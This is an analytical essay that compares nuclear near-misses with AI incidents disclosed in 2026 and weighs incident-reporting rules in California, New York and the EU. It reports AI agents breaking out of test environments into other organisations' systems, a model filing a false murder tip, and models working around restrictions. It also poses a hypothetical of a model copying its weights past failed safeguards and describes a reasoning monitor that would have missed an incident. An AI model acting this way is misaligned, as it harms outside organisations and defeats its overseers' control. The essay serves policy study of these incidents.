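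An outcome is due to control when equipment and procedures worked as intended, and to luck when it depended on something nobody had arranged. Control played a large part in ending the alarm of November 1979, because the system let officers at SAC check NORAD's display. Luck played more of a part in Perroots's advice to wait, which he gave before he knew of the alert in Poland.

Some commanders have said much the same. General George Butler, who took over SAC in 1991, credited the world's survival to "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", and suspected that the last had contributed most. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) quotes the remark from Schlosser's book.

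Overconfidence persists partly because governments hide the evidence against it. Aghlani points out that they want to avoid embarrassment as well as protect secrets. Even when cases become public, people reason from what they already know, so near-misses are soon "forgotten as non-events", according to the Chatham House report. Organisations also blame individuals for accidents, which lets them avoid examining the system. And because each complex failure looks unique, officials may conclude that they can learn nothing from it.

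Pelopidas also questions the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. He examined French records of the Cuban missile crisis because some of the sources of overconfidence were especially strong in France. If leaders do not always feel that fear, a peaceful outcome is weaker evidence that deterrence worked.

It is often hard to tell control from luck. The Chatham House report credits Petrov's scientific background for his decision. If a military deliberately puts such people on duty, their judgement is a safeguard rather than luck. Lewis and colleagues evidently thought this possible, since they recommended training officers to use good judgement and listen to their intuition. But Petrov said that his colleagues would have reported the alarm as a real attack, which suggests that the Soviet military had not built his kind of doubt into its system.

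Luck can also stop a false alarm from going further even when the alarm would not have led to war. If Podvig is right, a less sceptical officer on Petrov's shift would have passed the alarm to people who would have recognised it as false. Pelopidas therefore has a strong argument against treating past survival as proof of control, but it is much less useful for estimating how close any particular event came to disaster.

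### What the nuclear-armed states answer

Officials often reply that a near-miss shows safeguards working. In 2013 the US Air Force punished two missile officers for leaving a blast door open while one of the crew slept. Other officers told the Associated Press that crews left doors open this way more often than that case suggested. The Air Force insisted that the missiles had never been at risk because other protections were in place. That may well have been true of an open door, but the answer has the same weakness as the one Brown gave after the NORAD alarms.

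They can also say, with better evidence, that the old cases involved systems that no longer exist. The United States has taken its bombers off alert and replaced the bombs that worried Peurifoy. By 2013 the world had two-thirds fewer warheads than in 1986, and American and Russian missiles were aimed at the open ocean by default. These changes reduce the danger of a weapons accident more than the danger of a mistaken launch. Ocean targeting would not protect against a false warning, because a leader who believed the warning would choose real targets. Kimball noted in 2019 that each country still had hundreds of warheads it could fire within minutes of a presidential order.

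On the day the treaty banning nuclear weapons was adopted, the United States, Britain and France jointly declared that they did not intend ever to join it. Their main objection was that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. To answer it, campaigners would have to show that the risk of accidental war is greater than the risk of the wars that deterrence prevents, but neither side can measure either risk. Near-misses should raise estimates of the risk of accidental war, but they are not evidence of how likely war would be without deterrence. A government could therefore accept every case in the Chatham House report and still keep its weapons.

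Some scholars dispute that these cases were near-misses. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, reviewed the best-known episodes in *The Washington Quarterly* in 2017 and concluded that the world had not come as close to nuclear war as people often say. He mainly credited caution and careful custody of the weapons. Miles has made a similar argument about Able Archer. Chatham House (2022) acknowledged "a great deal of debate" over what counts as a near-miss and whether some of the historical cases were close calls.

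The retellings contain errors and doubtful claims that the sceptics can cite. Kimball gives the June 1980 alarm the cause of the November 1979 one. He also writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow, when the computer had already sent it. The Chatham House report accepts the story of Brzezinski's telephone call as part of the 1979 alarm, although the call's date and details are doubtful. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), a shorter version of the report for the public, states that four Soviet submarines near Cuba could launch a nuclear attack without orders from Moscow, but surviving officers have given conflicting accounts of their orders.

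Most of these errors make the events more dramatic. None of them casts doubt on the wreckage at Goldsboro or Brown's memoranda to Carter, and campaigners could have made their case from such evidence alone. By also repeating less reliable stories, they gave officials a reason to ignore that evidence.

### A treaty without nuclear-armed members

The treaty took effect in January 2021. Its first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, by which time 75 countries had ratified it. *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (Associated Press, in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

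Risk was central to what the members said. They condemned deterrence policies that "create unacceptable nuclear risks", as Jiji Press reports in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They called nuclear weapons a threat to the security of every state, as Austria had in a 2025 report on members' security concerns. They also warned that artificial intelligence in command and early-warning systems could add to the danger, and urged nuclear-armed states to keep those systems under human control. Harold Brown had offered the human check as a reassurance in 1980, and the members now feared losing it.

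Sympathetic observers did not claim that this had changed the policies of nuclear-armed states. In its statement to the conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the Arms Control Association credited the treaty with strengthening norms against nuclear threats and testing, but said it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states".

The older NPT, to which five of those states belong, did no better. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without agreement on how to address rising nuclear dangers. A late draft still mentioned "strategic risk reduction" but no longer included a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Nuclear-armed governments can accept a general phrase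 about reducing risk more easily than a limit on how they would use their weapons.

A policy window, in Kingdon's sense, did open for the ban treaty among governments without nuclear weapons. They recognised the problem, had the landmine treaty as a model, and could win a vote in the General Assembly without the consent of the countries that kept missiles ready to fire. Voters and allies made no comparable demand of Washington or Moscow in response to the same evidence, and both governments had already rejected the proposed solution.

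The disclosures also worked differently from a focusing event such as the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which puts pressure on a government for a year or two at most. The Goldsboro memorandum was already 44 years old when it came out, and diplomats could cite it at any conference. Old evidence can help a long campaign, but it doesn't give a government a deadline to act. The Oslo conference took place before most of this material appeared, and the treaty would probably have existed without it, though the case about risk would have been shorter.

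Melissa Parke, who spoke in New York for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, claimed some influence on the nuclear powers. The week before, Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and France had just widened its compensation law for victims of its tests. Whether or not the conference prompted these steps, both concerned people who said real explosions had harmed them.

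## Could serious incidents at AI companies go unnoticed in the same way?

The private companies that build the most capable AI models hold most of the evidence about how those models behave in testing, much as governments held nearly all the evidence about the nuclear near-misses. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents, several of which the people affected had not noticed.

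In one of these incidents, on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam, so it never reached the officers who check tips.

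Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The public learned of it two days later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police found the tip in their own records only after they knew to look for it, and they called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

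The tip was among the cases that Anthropic described on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most of them, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some cases involved federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in a statement.

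More serious incidents had come out in the summer. OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had reached beyond their test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later and found three cases within a day, the earliest from April. It published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

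The first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, had also missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August, in records the search had overlooked, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, using software to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as severe.

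At Goldsboro, engineers knew within days that one switch had prevented an explosion, and the government kept the finding secret. Nobody knew about the January incident for about seven months, including the company that owned the records. Birkland's condition that officials and the public learn of an event together can be met only if officials learn of it. NORAD is a closer parallel, since nobody there had counted instances of false computer data before June 1980. AI companies do keep the records, but they have so many that they need other AI models to read them.

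Those models can make mistakes too. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring tools would have caught the three incidents it had first disclosed. The live monitors caught them reliably. Another type of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was happening.

According to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, OpenAI and Anthropic had given documents to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*,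 these could open that month or slip to January. The Commission itself confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

### Redactions and dismissals

Outsiders sometimes get access to a company's records. In the autumn of 2026, METR used extensive private data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR discloses at the start of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

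METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The Pentagon was less open about Goldsboro, leaving the arming sequence out of its public summary with no hint that anything was missing. But readers still have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts cannot check whether it chose the right one.

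A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), illustrates what outside readers can add. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if someone notices in time that a model has crossed it, and until METR's review the public could rely only on the company's judgement.

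This kind of access also depends on employees feeling able to talk to the evaluators. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information. They disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

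Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the messages at issue are inside the company. The three may have broken a reasonable rule, but their dismissals could still deter others from speaking up. The three wrote that they feared communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Soviet officers who reprimanded Petrov for leaving his diary blank were also enforcing a real rule. An employee who has noticed something worrying, but is unsure how much she may tell an evaluator, can easily stay safe by saying nothing.

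Anthropic's agreement with METR on the test incidents is meant to remove that doubt. It lets employees share confidential information with METR's investigators and gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents. The first term is eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. But Anthropic signed the agreement voluntarily, and another company could decline to sign one.

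### What the law requires companies to report

California, New York and the European Union have each written rules requiring frontier AI developers to report some incidents. The rules differ more in how quickly developers must report than in which incidents they cover.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Companies must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways:

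- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or copies them out without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident;
- the company loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
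- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the last of these can apply when nobody has been harmed. The company must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

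New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its reporting deadline is shorter than California's, giving companies 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have covered more incidents, including a model acting on its own or a critical failure of safety controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A near-miss could have met that test. The amendments Hochul negotiated largely replaced this definition with California's wording, which spared companies from working to two definitions but removed the clause best suited to near-misses.

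The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, adds deadlines for a first report. They range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harms such as damage to property, and the deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

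| Rules | Can an incident without harm count? | Who receives the report, and when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Only if the model deceived its developer and this showed a higher risk of catastrophe | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | Largely as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Yearly reports by that office |
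| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Generally not, though the code covers serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | No routine publication |

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not suspend either state's law; only Congress or a court could do that.

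It is also disputed whether the European rules cover the incidents of 2026. The AI Act exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore think they fall outside the Act, while people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that they could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but neither company meant to test in the real world, so this helps the Commission only if a test that gets there by mistake counts as real-world testing. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU.

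Shorter reporting deadlines would not have revealed any of these incidents sooner, because each deadline starts when the company becomes aware of an incident or decides that one has occurred. Even if the false police tip had been reportable and Anthropic had told the police within hours of finding it, the tip would still have gone unnoticed for 72 days. For the January incident, the first seven months would not have counted toward the deadline. To shorten these delays, a law would have to require companies to search their records at set intervals, or to let someone else do so.

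### A Goldsboro inside an AI company

Three airmen died in the Goldsboro crash, but the nuclear bomb that nearly detonated hurt nobody. A hypothetical example shows how the reporting rules would treat an AI incident that nearly caused serious harm but hurt nobody.

Suppose a company is using an unreleased model for its own research. Three safeguards stop the model from sending its weights out of the company, but a faulty software update disables two of them. While working on a task that would go faster on a rented computer elsewhere, the model starts to copy its weights there. The third safeguard blocks the transfer. An engineer sees the alert the next morning, restores the other two safeguards and writes an internal report concluding that only the third safeguard prevented the loss of the company's most capable model.

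In California the company would not have to report this as a critical safety incident, because the weights never left, no one was injured, and the model did not hide what it was doing. If the model had disguised the transfer to get past a monitor, the company might have to report it, but only if its own employees decided that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The same would probably be true in New York from January.

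The event led to none of the harms listed in the EU rules. A blocked transfer is hard to describe as a serious breach, and the exemption for research before a model goes on the market might also apply.

Regulators might still hear about it indirectly. Large developers in California must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use, and a careful company would mention the failed safeguards there. Companies that have signed the European code must revise their risk reports when something seriously weakens the case that a model is safe. In both cases regulators would learn of the incident through the company's own assessment, much as Congress's nuclear specialists received Sandia's analysis in 1961, and the public would see neither the summaries nor the reports.

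Under the same definitions, a government would have required a report on Goldsboro because three men died, but the report could have left out the arm/safe switch.

There are decent reasons to draw the definitions narrowly. An office that received a report every time an AI model did something odd would soon be as used to the reports as NORAD's staff were to routine sensor alerts. "Near-miss" is also hard to define in law, because every safeguard that works prevents something. A company facing fines for failing to report might report everything, or stop its engineers from writing down that a single safeguard had prevented a disaster. But the original New York wording shows that legislators could find a middle course, since it required evidence of increased risk rather than of harm.

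Public databases fill only part of the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classes events as incidents if they have done harm and as hazards if they plausibly could, so it can include near-misses. Its entry on the Anthropic cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dates them to between April and July. The entry was published on 1 September, eight days before Anthropic disclosed the incident from January. A database that depends on public reports cannot include incidents that companies have not found or disclosed.

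Public data may also lack the details that would explain an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that investigators need records such as logs of an agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. Reporting systems built on public data seldom have either. They recommended that companies keep such records and give them to investigators on request.

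### How far the nuclear comparison holds

AI companies control the evidence much as the Air Force and Sandia did. The organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July learned of the breaches from the company, and the police learned of their false tip the same way. This control is incomplete, though. Once the police knew what to look for, they could check their own files, whereas nobody in North Carolina could check the Goldsboro switches. Governments have also begun to collect evidence themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute separately reported unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model during one of its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

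Companies also have reasons to fear how people will react, as Odom did when he argued against a White House study of accidental nuclear war. An AI company that admits to an incident may lose customers, be sued or get a letter from the Commission. Unlike Odom, it also has to worry about competitors, who would like to know how its newest models work and might use the incident to sell their own.

A harmless ending can reassure an AI company just as it reassured officials in 1980. In July, Anthropic took "cautious optimism" partly from one of the test incidents, in which its newest model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. In September, Anthropic reported that researchers had restarted the same run from various points in the record, and that the model carried on attacking in most of the new runs. It concluded that the original ending may have been lucky.

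A company that has kept a model and the record of what it did can repeat a near-miss many times and count how often it ends badly. This helps answer Pelopidas's question of whether control or luck produced a good outcome. Historians of the nuclear cases cannot send another officer into Petrov's bunker to face the same warning of five missiles, or rerun the morning on which Perroots advised Minter to wait.

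The method has limits. Anthropic also built a test resembling its most serious incident. The model involved took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models took such actions in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models always did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the result may not show what they would do on the real internet. An incident that depends on a particular user or on several companies' systems would be harder to recreate. The method also depends on the company running the test and publishing unwelcome results, as Anthropic did here.

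Trade secrecy is weaker than state classification. An official who published Parker Jones's memorandum in 1969 could have gone to prison, while an AI researcher who tells a newspaper about a safety problem more often risks dismissal or a lawsuit. Before the *Guardian* published the memorandum in 2013, the public could only request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government could refuse. The European Commission can demand documents from an AI company and, since August 2026, fine it up to 3 per cent of its annual sales. A company can also choose to release its own secrets at any time.

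SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they warn state or federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger. It does not give them the same protection if they go to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. In the nuclear cases, Jones and Peurifoy could write to their superiors, but it took Peurifoy sixteen years and a senator's help to get the worst of the missiles taken off alert.

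Competition gives Anthropic a reason to redact evidence that might help other developers, but it can also help bring incidents to light. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start searching, and two days later it found records suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the April incidents might have stayed hidden as long as the January one did, or longer. The American and Soviet warning commands had no such relationship. Petrov's superiors did not tell NORAD that sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm, though American engineers might have learned something from it.

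Perhaps the most important difference is that AI companies have quickly published some incidents themselves. Anthropic disclosed its first three cases six days after identifying them, whereas Americans waited more than half a century for Jones's account of Goldsboro. Because companies are still building and testing such models, people who read these reports can still demand changes, unlike those who read Jones's memorandum in 2013. This record is encouraging but incomplete, because outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have not disclosed.

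So far the companies have mostly made repairs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the suspicious records, and later paused some of its training. By the time of its October report, it had also cut off live internet access in its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Axios reports that both companies have taken steps such as slowing some releases or pausing some training, "but neither is stopping". NORAD's managers responded similarly, building a better test facility and keeping the missiles ready.

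### A resignation in September

Writers on AI safety often hope for a "warning shot", or potential focusing event: an AI incident alarming enough to make governments act but not bad enough to be a catastrophe. The breaches of the summer of 2026 looked like good candidates because they were sudden, they involved real organisations, and newspapers around the world reported them.

According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, however, the surge of public attention to AI risk that September followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His departure caused no damage and revealed no new incident. In one respect it met Birkland's conditions better than most of the incidents did, because the public learned of it at about the same time as everyone else, before anyone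 had investigated it and declared it closed.

A person with a conscience is also easier to write about than a misconfigured test, just as Petrov was easier to write about than the satellites he monitored. But when an insider resigns, people learn that the insider is worried without learning which fault to fix.

The incidents probably had some effect. They had been in the news for weeks, and on 9 September Anthropic published the fourth one and a harsher assessment of the others. Readers who had heard about agents breaking into other companies' systems were probably more willing to believe someone who called the companies irresponsible. It is impossible to tell from the surge of attention how much each event contributed.

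### The arguments over early disclosure

Supporters of early disclosure can point to the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own, Anthropic urged other developers to do the same, and the organisations it notified could start repairs. Anthropic also released the record of its most serious incident so that outside researchers could build on its analysis. In aviation, 92 people died after a warning about a misleading clearance failed to reach the crew who needed it. Several companies could also share a fault in how they test AI agents, particularly when they hire the same contractors. All four Anthropic incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner.

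The security objection is strongest for technical details. A full account of how an agent got into a system could help someone else do the same, which is a reason to withhold those details until the owner has fixed the system. That risk doesn't justify hiding that an incident occurred. METR's list of what it was not allowed to discuss shows that a company can keep information secret while acknowledging that it is withholding something.

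The worry that disclosure helps competitors is harder to judge. Publishing information that would speed up other developers might increase the danger that disclosure was supposed to reduce. But withholding it also protects the company's business, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive matters without seeing the redacted text. An evaluator who has seen it could at least report whether the stated reason seems fair.

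Speed also makes mistakes more likely. In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models' values and judgement. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed, and said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. Newspapers also add errors. The Straits Times, carrying an AFP report, listed the White House among the organisations affected by the October incidents, but Anthropic said the White House had only received a briefing.

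Six weeks is a short wait for a correction compared with the decades that some of the nuclear cases took. But the first explanation usually reaches more people than the second, as happened with the story of the wrong tape at NORAD. Companies could reduce the harm by immediately publishing what happened and waiting to explain why until they have investigated.

The public may also grow tired of such reports, or suspicious of them. In September alone OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. A stream of minor cases could make a serious one harder to recognise. Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* notes that after OpenAI's announcement in July, people argued about how the company had presented the news and what its motives were. A company that reports a dangerous model also tells customers that the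 model is powerful. Ranking incidents by severity would help with fatigue, provided someone outside the company could challenge the ranking.

Voluntary disclosure can count against the company that makes it, a difficulty that the nuclear cases did not raise. The Commission is preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents that both companies had announced. A developer that never searched its records would have nothing to announce, and so far would have attracted less attention. American aviation regulators had a similar problem in 1975, when pilots would not report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Promising leniency would encourage companies to come forward, but would be hard to defend to an organisation whose systems an AI agent had broken into.

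Regulators could avoid part of that conflict by punishing companies more severely for failing to look for incidents than for the incidents themselves. They could require regular searches of test records, and treat a near-miss more leniently if the company reports it promptly than if an evaluator or a former employee uncovers it. The company would still have to pay for any damage. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR to review their incidents, but only after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wanted the companies to bring in outside reviewers before anything went wrong.
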